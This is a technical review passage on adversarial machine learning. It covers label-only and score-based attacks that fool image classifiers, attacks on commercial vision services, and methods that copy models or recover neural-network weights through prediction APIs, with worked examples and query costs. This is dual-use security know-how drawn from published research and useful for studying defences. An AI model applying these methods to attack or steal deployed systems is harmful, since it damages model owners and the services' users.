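A two-dimensional example shows why moving away from the boundary helps. The original is at (0, 0), and the boundary is the horizontal line at height 1, with wrong labels above it. The closest adversarial point is (0, 1), at a distance of 1. If the attacker's current boundary point is (3, 1), its distance from the original is 3.16. A step of 2 straight up leads to (3, 3), and the line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (1, 1), only 1.41 away. A further step of 1 up leads to (1, 2), and the next search finds (0.5, 1), at a distance of 1.12. With hundreds of thousands of dimensions, the estimated direction is much less accurate than "straight up", so real attacks need many more rounds.

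At the boundary, labels work surprisingly well for estimating this direction. From a label, the attacker learns only which side of the boundary a randomly altered copy of the image falls on, whereas with a score it would also learn how far the alteration moved the image toward or away from the wrong class. In a linear model with many input values, an attacker with labels needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many altered copies as an attacker with exact scores to estimate the direction equally well. The difference is far larger away from the boundary, where scores still change but all the labels are the same. The label-only attacker therefore uses most of its extra queries to find the boundary and return to it after every step.

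### Searching over directions

Cheng and colleagues turned the problem around in a different way. From the original image, every direction θ leads to the boundary after some distance D(θ), and the attacker wants the direction with the smallest distance. A label jumps from right to wrong, but D(θ) usually changes smoothly as the direction changes slightly, so an attacker can minimize it with the same kind of gradient estimate that NES applies to scores:

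g = (D(θ + βu) − D(θ)) / β · u

where u is a random Gaussian vector and β is small (0.005 in their tests). They averaged 20 such estimates for each step. To measure D for a slightly changed direction, the attacker starts from the previous distance, moves outward or inward by 1% at a time until the label changes, and finishes with a binary search. They proved that the number of steps the method needs to settle grows at most in proportion to the number of input values, provided that D is smooth enough.

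On ResNet-50, the attack usually called Opt reached an average ℓ2 distance of 3.11 with about 237,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed more queries to reach 3.77. In targeted attacks on small color photographs, however, Opt ended with slightly larger alterations than the Boundary Attack. Opt also works on models that have no gradient, such as gradient-boosted decision trees, which classify through a long series of yes-or-no tests. About 30,000 queries were enough to find small alterations that fooled such models.

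Each measurement of D takes several queries because it requires a binary search. A successor, Sign-OPT, uses only one query for each random change of direction. It tests the new direction at the current distance, and the label shows whether the boundary in that direction is nearer or farther.

RayS, also from 2020, shrinks the set of directions instead. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker loses nothing by changing every value by the full amount, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs, one for each value. RayS starts with all signs equal, flips the signs of large blocks and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer. It then repeats this with smaller and smaller blocks. Starting with large blocks speeds up early progress, because image classifiers often react to a change over a whole region.

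RayS still uses about ten queries to measure the distance to the boundary accurately each time it finds a better direction. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) skips this measurement, because the attacker only needs to know which of two directions has the closer boundary. Say the best distance so far is 0.40 and, unknown to the attacker, the boundary is at 0.22 in direction A and at 0.31 in direction B. The attacker tests both directions at 0.40, and both change the label. At 0.20, neither does. At 0.30, only A does, so the attacker chooses A after six queries. Two binary searches to a precision of 0.001 would have taken about 18. The attacker records 0.30 as the distance for A, which is too high, but later rounds can correct it.

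The number of rounds depends on the test distance. If each direction independently has a probability a of changing the label at that distance, the probability that exactly one does is 2a(1 − a). This is largest at a = 1/2, where half of all tests separate the two directions. The attacker then needs two tests on average, or four queries. A variant called ADBA-md therefore sets the test distance at the estimated median of the distances to the boundary rather than halfway between the limits. It used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison on six image classifiers. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* also tests two directions at one distance.

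The table collects query counts for label-only attacks on ImageNet.

| Goal and norm | Attack | Measured by | Model | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ℓ2 | Boundary Attack (2017) | Brendel and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 1.2 million (mean) | Run to convergence |
| Untargeted, ℓ2 | Boundary Attack (2017) | Cheng and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 260,797 (mean) | Mean distance 3.77 |
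| Untargeted, ℓ2 | Opt (2018) | Cheng and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 237,342 (mean) | Mean distance 3.11 |
| Untargeted, ℓ∞ up to 0.05 | Opt (2018) | Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 1,387 (median) | 9.2% success |
| Untargeted, ℓ∞ up to 0.05 | Sign-OPT (2020) | Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 1,727 (median) | 22.5% success |
| Untargeted, ℓ∞ up to 0.05 | HopSkipJump (2020) | Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 401 (median) | 12.7% success |
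| Untargeted, ℓ∞ up to 0.05 | RayS (2020) | Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 721 (median) | 98.8% success |
| Untargeted, ℓ∞ up to 0.05 | ADBA (2024) | Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 339 (median) | 97.9% success |
| Untargeted, ℓ∞ up to 0.05 | ADBA-md (2024) | Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 273 (median) | 99.3% success |
| Targeted, ℓ∞ up to 0.05 | NES with labels (2018) | Ilyas and colleagues | Inception V3 | 2.7 million (median) | 90% success |

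Wang and colleagues allowed each attack 10,000 queries per image. Their median query counts evidently cover only the images on which an attack succeeded, because HopSkipJump failed on 87% of images and still has a median of 401. That median therefore describes only the easiest eighth of the images. RayS and the two ADBA variants succeeded on nearly all images, so their medians can be compared fairly, and ADBA-md's is less than half of RayS's.

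For untargeted attacks under an ℓ∞ limit, hiding the scores now adds a few hundred queries per image. Targeted attacks remain much harder when the attacker sees only labels. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores almost always succeed.

Query counts alone are an incomplete measure of an attack's efficiency. Among untargeted label-only attacks on Inception V3, one based on Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the boundary to choose each query, fooled the classifier on more images than RayS did at low query counts. But its calculations on the attacker's own computer are slow, and RayS did much better when the attacks were compared by running time. An attacker who can query a model for free might therefore prefer RayS.

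### Using scores at the boundary

Methods from label-only attacks have since improved score-based attacks. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) observe in *GSBAK* that older score-based attacks push the original image in a promising direction, whereas the better label-only attacks explore the boundary. Their attack first follows estimated gradients from the original image to the boundary. It then works like HopSkipJump, except that it weights each random alteration by a score. In an untargeted attack, the weight is the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. It is positive on the wrong side of the boundary and negative on the correct side, like the +1 and −1 of HopSkipJump, but it also shows how far the copy has moved. The attack then searches for a closer boundary point along a semicircle, a step taken from CGBA, the label-only method mentioned in the previous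 section.

The K in the attack's name refers to the attacker's goal, which is to replace all of the model's top K predictions. The attack uses the probabilities of every class, so it does not fill the gap in research on top-k outputs. For K target classes, it tests how each random alteration affects each of them and gives more weight to alterations that raise the probabilities of several. It discards alterations that keep the target classes on top but lower all their probabilities.

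Reza and colleagues compared the attack with Square Attack on ResNet-50. In targeted attacks on the top label with an ℓ2 limit of 4 and up to 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 71.6% of images, and Square Attack on 35.5%. With a limit of 2 and 40,000 queries, the rates were 69.9% and 29.6%. Square Attack did about as well only in easy cases. In untargeted attacks with a limit of 4 and 1,000 queries, both succeeded on about 75% of images. Reza and colleagues did not run the best label-only attacks in these tests, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the scores and how much from following the boundary.

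### Attacks on cloud services

Commercial services pose many difficulties that researchers avoid by attacking their own copy of a model. Ilyas and colleagues tried their partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision, which returned lists of varying length and did not publish the full set of labels it could assign. They started from a photograph of a dog and produced an image that looked like a photograph of skiers, which the service labeled "dog" with a score of 91%. "Snow" and "winter" were still on the list, with 84% and 67%. The image differed from the skier photograph by up to 0.1 per pixel value, twice the limit in their ImageNet tests.

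Brendel and colleagues attacked two Clarifai models, one that recognizes more than 500 brands and one that recognizes more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned scores, but the Boundary Attack used only the top name. The Clarifai models were harder to fool than the ImageNet models. A few images, such as one with a Shell logo, needed only tiny alterations. For most, the mean squared alteration was at least ten thousand times as large, and some altered images had slightly visible noise.

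Both demonstrations cover only a handful of images and give no success rate for the service, so they establish only that such attacks were possible in 2017 and 2018. At Clarifai's 2018 price, with the first 2,500 predictions free, the median targeted attack by Ilyas and colleagues would have cost about $22 with full scores, $113 with the top-1 score and $6,500 with labels only. An untargeted attack with ADBA-md takes a median of 273 queries, which would have been free, though the provider might have noticed the long run of similar images and cut the attacker off.

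## How well can a model be copied from scores and from labels?

An attacker who plans to send a model many queries can often save money by copying it first. Queries to the copy are free, the provider cannot see them, and the attacker can read the copy's weights and use its gradients.

Jagielski and colleagues measure a copy by its accuracy, the share of inputs on which it gives the correct answer, and its fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the target. A thief who wants to offer a rival service needs accuracy, while an attacker who wants to prepare adversarial examples on the copy needs it to reproduce even the target's mistakes, so that inputs that fool the copy also fool the target. The two goals conflict whenever the target is imperfect. If the target is right 84% of the time, a copy that is always right agrees with it only 84% of the time.

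A more ambitious attacker wants the weights themselves. Answers alone never completely determine a neural network's weights, because different weights can produce identical answers. In the most common type of network, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every answer unchanged. The next section covers how close an attacker can get with deep networks. For simpler models, a little algebra is enough to recover the weights.

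### Solving for the weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, started with logistic regression, the two-class linear model whose margin an earlier section worked out. It computes z = w·x + b and returns the score h = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Solving the second formula for z gives

ln(h / (1 − h)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose x and knows the left side from the score, so only the d weights and the constant b are unknown. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them.

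Suppose a lender's model decides on small loans from an applicant's savings and debt, both in units of $10,000. The attacker sends three made-up applicants:

| Savings | Debt | Score for "approve" | ln(h / (1 − h)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1.000 | b = 1.000 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9820 | 3.999 | w₁ + b = 3.999 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2689 | −1.000 | w₂ + b = −1.000 |

The first row gives b = 1, and subtracting it from the other two gives weights of 3 for savings and −2 for debt, apart from small rounding errors. The attacker can now calculate, without querying the model, that an applicant with savings of 1 and debt of 1 would get a score of 0.8808. Any three applicants would work, as long as their points do not lie on one line. The labels alone would have been "approve", "approve" and "refuse", which fit countless other models.

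Tramèr and colleagues copied a logistic regression for each of their two-class datasets this way, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the target on every tested input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. At Google's minimum price at the time for models that customers offered to others, $0.50 per thousand queries, each attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries does not depend on how much data the owner used for training, so an expensive dataset offers no protection. The attacker can also send all the queries in one batch, because none depends on an earlier answer.

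Softmax models with more than two classes have one set of weights per class. Tramèr and colleagues treated the scores as a system of nonlinear equations and fitted a copy to them numerically, using one query per unknown weight, or 260 on average. Fewer queries should be enough, because the scores reveal the differences between logits. These differences are linear in the d input features, so d + 1 queries determine all of them. Copying their largest model, which recognized handwritten digits from 64 features, would then take 65 queries instead of 650.

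They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's service. Copying the digit model took 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents. A model that predicted income was harder to copy because Amazon sorted each number into a bin before applying the weights. They found the bin edges by searching for the values where the score jumped, and copied the model with 1,485 queries for 15 cents. Both copies matched their targets on every tested input.

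Copies of small neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 units were fitted by gradient descent, which may settle on a solution that differs from the target. With 1,112 queries, a copy of a network with 2,225 weights agreed with the original on 98.17% of test inputs and 94.32% of random ones. With 11,125 queries, both figures exceeded 99.9%.

Even an approximate copy can let another attack succeed with far fewer queries. An earlier method could reconstruct the faces of people in a face-recognition model's training data, but needed about 800,000 queries for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make a copy with 412,160 weights, then ran the reconstruction on the copy. The resulting faces looked the same as those from the original model.

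### Scores that identify the leaves of a tree

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as "are savings above $40,000?", until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label and score. Because the score changes only in jumps between leaves, it gives the attacker no equations to solve. But it often differs from leaf to leaf, so the attacker can use it to identify which leaf an input reached.

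Suppose a lender's decision tree returns "approve, 0.87431" for an applicant with savings of $50,000. The attacker changes only the savings and gets "refuse, 0.91204" at zero and "approve, 0.96250" at $100,000. The three scores come from different leaves, so the tree must test savings at one threshold below $50,000 and another above it. Binary search finds them at $40,000 and $60,000. With labels alone, the attacker would find the first threshold and miss the second, because the leaves on both sides of it return "approve". The attacker repeats the search for every other feature, then does the same from each new leaf.

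Tramèr and colleagues tested their method on decision trees from BigML, a service that let model owners charge others for predictions. The method works perfectly when every leaf has a unique combination of label and score. One tree, which predicted how people like their steak, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations, and the copy agreed with the original on 86.40% of random inputs.

BigML accepted queries with missing features, and its answers also listed the features that the tree had tested, so an incomplete query revealed what the tree would test next. With this information, the attack copied the steak tree perfectly. It took 1,150 queries for a credit tree with 26 leaves and 29,609 for a tax tree with 318 leaves. If a provider removed the scores but kept the list of tested features, its answers would still help an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to copy trees from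 labels alone.

### Finding the weights from labels

For linear models, a label-only method existed more than a decade before the equation-solving attack. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied spam filters that reveal only whether a message is spam. Their method finds one weight at a time by measuring how far a feature has to move before the label changes. On the lender's model from the first example, it works like this:

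1. The attacker starts with one approved applicant, with savings of 1 and no debt, and one refused applicant, with no savings and a debt of 1. The attacker turns the first into the second one feature at a time. Removing the savings leaves the label at "approve", and adding the debt changes it to "refuse". Debt therefore has a negative weight, which the attacker sets to −1. This is allowed because multiplying all the weights and b by the same positive number changes no label.
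2. With savings at zero, a binary search over debt finds the boundary at 0.5.
3. The attacker adds one more unit of debt, for a total of 1.5. Since debt has a weight of −1, the applicant is now one unit short of approval.
4. The attacker raises the savings until the label changes, which happens at 0.667. These savings made up exactly one unit, so their weight is 1/0.667, or 1.5. A model with more features needs a search like this for each of them.

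The boundary at a debt of 0.5 also gives b = 0.5. The copy's weights and constant are exactly half the true ones, so it assigns every applicant the correct label but gets the scores wrong. For example, it gives the applicant with savings of 1 and no debt a score of 0.88 instead of 0.98. Finding the boundary to three decimals takes a little over 20 queries in this example, whereas three scores were enough to find the weights and constant, including their scale.

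Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. A spammer only wants the easiest change that gets a message through, so the attacker does not need a full copy of the model. To find that change, the attacker needs the feature with the most weight relative to how hard it is to change.

Features that can only be on or off, such as whether a word appears in a message, cause trouble because an attacker cannot vary them gradually to find where the label changes. Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether such a feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every filter. But if every change counts equally, an attacker can efficiently find a message that passes the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

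### Retraining on queried points

Tramèr and colleagues also tried a more general approach, querying many points and training a new model on the labels. The simplest version picks the points at random. Another uses line searches to find points near the target's boundary. The most successful version, adaptive retraining, first queries random points and trains a rough copy. It then queries new points near the copy's own boundary, where the copy is least certain, and retrains. It repeats this until the query budget runs out.

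For two-class linear models, adaptive retraining needed 827 queries on average to agree with the target on over 99% of tested inputs. Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 on average and 5,650 at most, roughly 50 times as many as equation-solving, but it was the better method for attackers who could make that many queries. Adaptive retraining also worked about as well when the service converted the inputs into features itself. Lowd and Meek's method fails in that setting because the attacker can no longer change each feature freely.

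Lowd and Meek's method does not apply to models with three or more classes. Adaptive retraining copied softmax models with over 99.9% agreement, but took 26,000 queries on average, 100 times as many as with scores. For the small neural networks, choosing the points carefully gave little benefit over choosing them at random. With 108,200 queries per network on average, the copies agreed with their targets on 99.16% of test inputs and 98.24% of random ones. (Tramèr and colleagues print these figures as error rates, evidently by mistake.)

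| Target | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels | Price with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 (every tested label equal) | 827 (over 99% agreement) | $0.41 |
| Softmax regression | 260 (every tested label equal) | 26,000 (over 99.9% agreement) | $13 |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 (over 99.9% agreement) | 108,200 (98–99% agreement) | $54 |

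The prices use Google's minimum of $0.50 per thousand queries and are low because the models are tiny. The neural networks received 100 label queries per weight. At that rate, copying an image classifier with 193 million weights, the size of one that Jagielski and colleagues attacked, would take 19.3 billion queries and cost almost $10 million. Attackers of large networks therefore train a surrogate to match the network only on the kinds of input that interest them.

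### Copying deep networks

In 2017, Papernot and colleagues published an attack on deep networks that needs only labels. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defense against model stealing, explains that attacks of this type start with a few images from the target's training data, then repeatedly make slightly altered versions to query. If every image yields one new version per round, 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. According to Tramèr and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues aimed for a copy that agreed with the target on only about 80% of inputs, and adversarial examples made on it still had a high probability of fooling the target. Such copies are poor for theft because, as *D-ADD* notes, they are much less accurate than copies made by other attacks. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) also notes that the method has succeeded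 only on small datasets.

Knockoff Nets aims for accuracy and uses scores. In this attack, which comes from Orekondy (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, the attacker sends the target a large number of ordinary images and trains a surrogate on the returned scores. The images need not have anything to do with the target's task. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs on five targets:

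| Target's task | Classes | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 256 | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Eye disease in retina images | 5 | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| Animals and vehicles | 10 | 94.6% | 88.2% |

ImageNet shares no traffic-sign classes with the target, yet the traffic-sign copy was only about three percentage points less accurate than the target. The retina copy did much worse. The conditions favored the attacker, because the target and the copy both started from the same network, already trained on ImageNet. Atli and colleagues found that copies became less accurate if they used a different architecture, if the images were less varied, or if the service returned only the predicted class. Copies can improve if the attacker has images like those in the target's training data.

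A model can be copied even from its labels on unrelated images. Jagielski and colleagues list a 2018 attack, Copycat CNN, that trains a copy on the target model's labels for random, unlabeled images.

Researchers still use score-based attacks. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) runs Knockoff Nets and a second attack that trains on returned probabilities, and describes this as following the standard setting. The attacker is given 20% of each dataset for queries, so the inputs resemble the target's training data, unlike those in the original Knockoff Nets attack.

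### Why scores teach a copy more

Scores help because they change what the surrogate learns from each image. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss pushes each of the surrogate's logits up or down in proportion to the desired score minus the surrogate's current score. Take the photograph from the first section, which the target scores 0.6421 for dog, 0.3189 for wolf and 0.0390 for fox, and suppose that a half-trained surrogate currently gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20:

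| Class | Surrogate's score | Push from the target's scores | Push from the label "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.50 | +0.142 | +0.500 |
| Wolf | 0.30 | +0.019 | −0.300 |
| Fox | 0.20 | −0.161 | −0.200 |

Training on the scores slightly raises the surrogate's score for wolf and lowers its score for fox, and the scores stop changing once they match the target's. Training on the label pushes wolf down even harder than fox, although the target gives wolf a substantial score, and it continues until the surrogate's score for dog reaches 1. With labels alone, the surrogate can learn how similar dogs and wolves are only indirectly, from other photographs that the target labels "wolf".

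Scores matter most when the query images are unrelated to the task. If a bird classifier labels a photograph of a teapot "albatross", the label is nearly arbitrary, but all 200 scores together show how the teapot's shapes and colors count toward each species. This probably explains much of the loss of accuracy that Atli and colleagues saw with labels.

An attacker with scores can also give the small ones more weight. Jagielski and colleagues raised each probability to the power 1/1.5 and rescaled the results to sum to one. In the example, this changes the target's scores to 0.561 for dog, 0.352 for wolf and 0.087 for fox, which more than doubles the score for fox.

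If most of the probability is in a few classes, the attacker loses little when the service hides the other scores. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They queried it with ImageNet images, either 10% of the training set (about 130,000) or all of it, and trained copies with two architectures. The table gives the share of test images for which the correct class was among the copy's five highest-ranked classes.

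| Copy | Share of images queried | Trained on ImageNet's own labels | Trained on all 1,000 scores | Trained on top-5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-50 | 10% | 81.86% | 82.71% | 82.97% |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 10% | 83.50% | 84.81% | 85.00% |
| ResNet-v2-50 | 100% | 92.45% | 93.00% | 93.12% |
| ResNet-v2-200 | 100% | 93.70% | 94.26% | 94.21% |

Copies trained on the top-5 scores were as good as those trained on all the scores, with small differences in both directions. Training on scores beat training on ImageNet's labels by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. ImageNet's labels come from people, whereas a label-only attacker would have the target's labels, including its mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues did not train a copy on the target's labels, so the gap does not measure what a provider would gain by hiding scores.

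### Replacing answers with unlabeled data

An attacker who has many relevant images can copy a model well by querying it on only a few of them. Jagielski and colleagues did this with MixMatch, a training method that guesses labels for the unqueried images and trains on those guesses as well as the target's answers. Their target classified small color photographs into ten classes with 95.75% accuracy. After 250 queries, the MixMatch copy reached 87.98% accuracy, while a copy trained only on the queried images reached 53.35%. Even with 4,000 queries, the second approach reached only 86.51%.

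These copies learned from the target's scores, but MixMatch was designed for datasets in which each labeled image has a single class, so a label-only attacker could use it too. The main obstacle is getting the data, because Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker all 50,000 of the target's training images, without their labels, and few attackers would have those.

Fidelity is harder to improve. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing-image classifier with the same training images and settings as the target. On average, the copies gave the same label as the target on 93.4% of test images but only 67.1% of adversarial examples. Neural networks start from random weights and see the training data in random order, so two runs end up with different decision boundaries. Even with both fixed, agreement was only 93.7%, because graphics processors also introduce small differences.

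*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the maximum fidelity for an attacker with the full training data and settings, but fidelity can go higher. In preliminary experiments on the same clothing pictures, Jagielski and colleagues raised it from 95% to 96.5% by training the copy to match the target's gradients as well as its scores. Services do not normally return gradients, but the result suggests that more detailed answers can still improve fidelity when more data of the same kind would not.

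### Copying without any data

Some attackers have no suitable images. *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) starts with random noise, queries the target with it and trains a surrogate on the returned probabilities. The first surrogate is poor, but the attacker can use its gradients to make better inputs. In the version that usually worked best, the attacker picks a random list of scores and alters a noise image until the surrogate returns roughly those scores. The attacker then queries the target with the new images, retrains the surrogate and repeats the process. As the surrogate improves, the images become more similar to the target's training data.

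Only the training step uses the target's answers, so the attacker could run the same loop with labels, though the surrogate would learn less from each image. Other data-free attacks depend more on scores. *D-ADD* describes some that create inputs on which the target and the surrogate disagree as much as possible. To improve such an input, the attacker has to estimate a gradient, as in evasion, so a label-only attacker would first have to find the decision boundary for a very large number of inputs.

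Attacks without data need many queries even when the model returns scores. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that two such attacks, MAZE and DFME, need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. At Google's 2016 minimum price, a million queries would cost $500, and the 100,000 that Atli and colleagues used would cost $50.

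## Can a network's exact weights be recovered from labels?

Attackers can recover the weights of some small neural networks from labels alone, accurately enough that the copy gives the same label as the original on nearly every input. Most of these attacks come from cryptographers, who noticed that a network resembles a block cipher, an encryption method that alternates linear and nonlinear steps. The weights correspond to the cipher's secret key. The attacker can't recover details that don't affect the network's answers, such as the original order of the neurons in a layer.

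Until 2024, attacks that recovered a network's exact weights needed its exact logits. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that the researchers who developed those earlier attacks regarded returning only labels as a defense.

### Kinks in exact outputs

These attacks target networks made of ReLU neurons. Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. If the result is positive, the neuron is on and passes the result to the next layer. Otherwise, it is off and passes on zero. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so one linear formula describes it. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its neurons divide the input space into cells, each with its own linear formula. A critical point is an input at which one neuron switches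 on or off.

Suppose a network with three inputs x, y and u contains the neuron max(0, 2x + y + u − 3). The neuron's output is added directly to the logit, and in the region considered here the rest of the network contributes x − y. The logit is then x − y when the neuron is off and 3x + u − 3 when it is on.

| Neuron | Slope in x | Slope in y | Slope in u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | −1 | 0 |
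| On | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker who sees exact logits can hold y and u at zero and raise x. The logit is 1.4 at x = 1.4, 1.5 at x = 1.5 and 1.8 at x = 1.6, so the slope jumps from 1 to 3 at a kink at x = 1.5. The attacker measures the slopes in x, y and u on each side of the kink, and the differences between the two sides are the neuron's weights, 2, 1 and 1. The neuron's sum is zero at the kink, so its constant is −3. If the network multiplied the neuron's output by 5, the differences would be 10, 5 and 5, so the attacker learns the weights only up to a scale that the next layer can offset.

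The sign is a bigger problem. The reversed neuron max(0, 3 − 2x − y − u) would produce the same logits if the rest of the network added 3x + u − 3. From this kink alone, the attacker cannot tell on which side the neuron is active.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used kinks to attack networks layer by layer. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and treat them as the inputs to the second. But for most networks, the attacker had to find the neurons' signs by trying combinations. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has 2^256, which no computer could search. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to determine each sign separately, using the fact that the logits tend to change faster on the side of a kink where the neuron is on. They demonstrated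 it on a network with eight hidden layers and about 1.25 million weights.

### The first attack with labels

All of this depends on logits with 64-bit precision. An attacker who sees only labels can't detect the kink at x = 1.5, because the logit is well above zero on both sides and the label stays the same. The label changes only at the decision boundary, where the logit is zero or, with more than two classes, where the two highest logits are equal.

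But the decision boundary also consists of flat pieces, one for each cell it passes through. In the example, it follows x − y = 0 while the neuron is off and 3x + u − 3 = 0 while the neuron is on. The two pieces meet at the point (1, 1, 0), among others, and the bend there shows where the neuron switches between off and on.

Chen, Dong and colleagues were the first to recover weights from labels. They measured the direction of the boundary in different cells, and each measurement gave them part of the information about the weights. For a network with n neurons, they found that measurements in n + 1 suitably chosen cells provide all of it. They attacked networks with up to 100,000 weights in several hours on a single processor core.

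That number of weights makes the attack look more powerful than it is. With d inputs, n neurons, k hidden layers and a chosen precision ε, the approximate costs are

queries: d · 2^n · log₂(1/ε)

computing steps: n · 2^(n² + n + k)

Adding inputs adds weights but only slightly increases the queries and steps needed, while adding neurons increases them greatly. With four neurons in two hidden layers, the second formula gives about 17 million steps, and with ten neurons it gives 5 × 10^34. The attack also works only for two classes. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, which presents the next major attack, reports that the largest network broken by this earlier one had four neurons. It also describes the earlier attack's number of queries as polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, although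 the number given by the formula above doubles with each added neuron.

### Following the boundary

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, search for the bends directly:

1. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and finds a point on the decision boundary between them by binary search.
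2. The attacker steps a short distance in a random direction and finds a second boundary point nearby.
3. The attacker continues along the line through both points. It stays on the boundary until the boundary bends away from it, which locates the bend.
4. On each side of the bend, the attacker measures which way the boundary faces by changing one input slightly and finding how far another input must move to return to the boundary. On the piece x − y = 0, raising x by 0.01 requires raising y by 0.01, so the two slopes are equal and opposite. The attacker repeats this for every input.

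The attacker now knows the directions (1, −1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), but not their lengths, because the attacker cannot tell from labels how steeply the logit rises. Subtracting one direction from the other is therefore no longer enough to find the neuron's weights, but the weights must still be some mixture of the two. Suppose the attacker finds another bend caused by the same neuron, where the rest of the network adds y − u. The directions there are (0, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 0). Both pairs can produce only (2, 1, 1) and its multiples, so the neuron's weights must be a multiple of (2, 1, 1).

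The attacker also has to know which bends come from the same neuron. In the three-input example, any two bends share a direction, so a shared direction doesn't show that they come from the same neuron. With thousands of inputs, bends from different first-layer neurons almost never share a direction, so the attacker can compare bends in pairs and group the ones that match. For deeper layers, the attacker first passes everything through the layers already recovered.

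To find a neuron's sign, the attacker starts at one of its bends and walks along the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer causes another bend. The walk is usually shorter on the side where the neuron is on, because its output then adds to the changes that reach later layers. A rough calculation suggests that later neurons change about 1.4 times as fast on that side, and Carlini and colleagues measured about 1.2. Single comparisons are often wrong, so the attacker takes a majority vote over many bends. If each comparison is right only 55% of the time, about 1,000 votes give 99% confidence, and if it is right 65% of the time, about 100 are enough.

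Carlini and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts small color photographs into ten classes and has 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 weights. They recovered the weights up to sign in about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, usually to at least 18 bits of precision. Finding the signs took about 8.5 hours, and all were correct, although 13 neurons needed a second round of votes.

The test was not a complete attack, however. The researchers calculated the boundary's directions from the network's own weights, which a real attacker does not have, and assumed perfect knowledge of all earlier layers when attacking each layer. The 16 hours also exclude the time needed to group the bends, which they expected to take weeks if done naively with a million bends. They left a complete, optimized attack to future work.

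### The dispute over polynomial time

Carlini and colleagues claim that their attack needs only a polynomial number of queries and polynomial computing time. If so, a larger network takes more queries and time to attack, but without the exponential growth that came with the sign combinations.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that the claim depends on the hidden assumption that the attacker can find bends for every neuron with a reasonable number of queries. This is plausible when each neuron is on for about half of all inputs. In their experiments with trained networks, however, some neurons almost never switched, and in deeper networks the number of queries needed to see certain neurons switch grew exponentially. If a neuron is off for one random input in a billion, an attacker who tries inputs at random needs about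 a billion of them to see it off once.

Neurons that are always off don't hinder the attack, because they contribute nothing to the output. A neuron that is always on contributes to the next layer whatever the network's input, so the attacker needs its weights to calculate that layer's inputs correctly. According to Ito and colleagues, a single such neuron can stop the attack, and if no input switches it off, no number of queries will produce a bend.

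Carlini and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledged that the attack fails for a neuron that plays no role in shaping the boundary, but considered such cases unlikely in normally trained networks. Some neurons in their own network were rarely on, which is partly why the later layers required millions of bends and the early ones a few thousand, but they still recovered the network. Canales-Martínez and colleagues, who had mentioned always-on neurons as a possibility, found none in theirs.

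Ito and colleagues also offer a way around the problem. A neuron that is always on passes its sum h = w·x + b through unchanged. A neuron in the next layer that multiplies h by c receives c·w·x + c·b, which is linear in x. The attacker can therefore recover the combined effect of both layers from bends caused by the next layer, where switches are easier to find. The copy's weights may differ from the original's, but it gives the same answers as long as the neurons treated as always on or always off stay that way.

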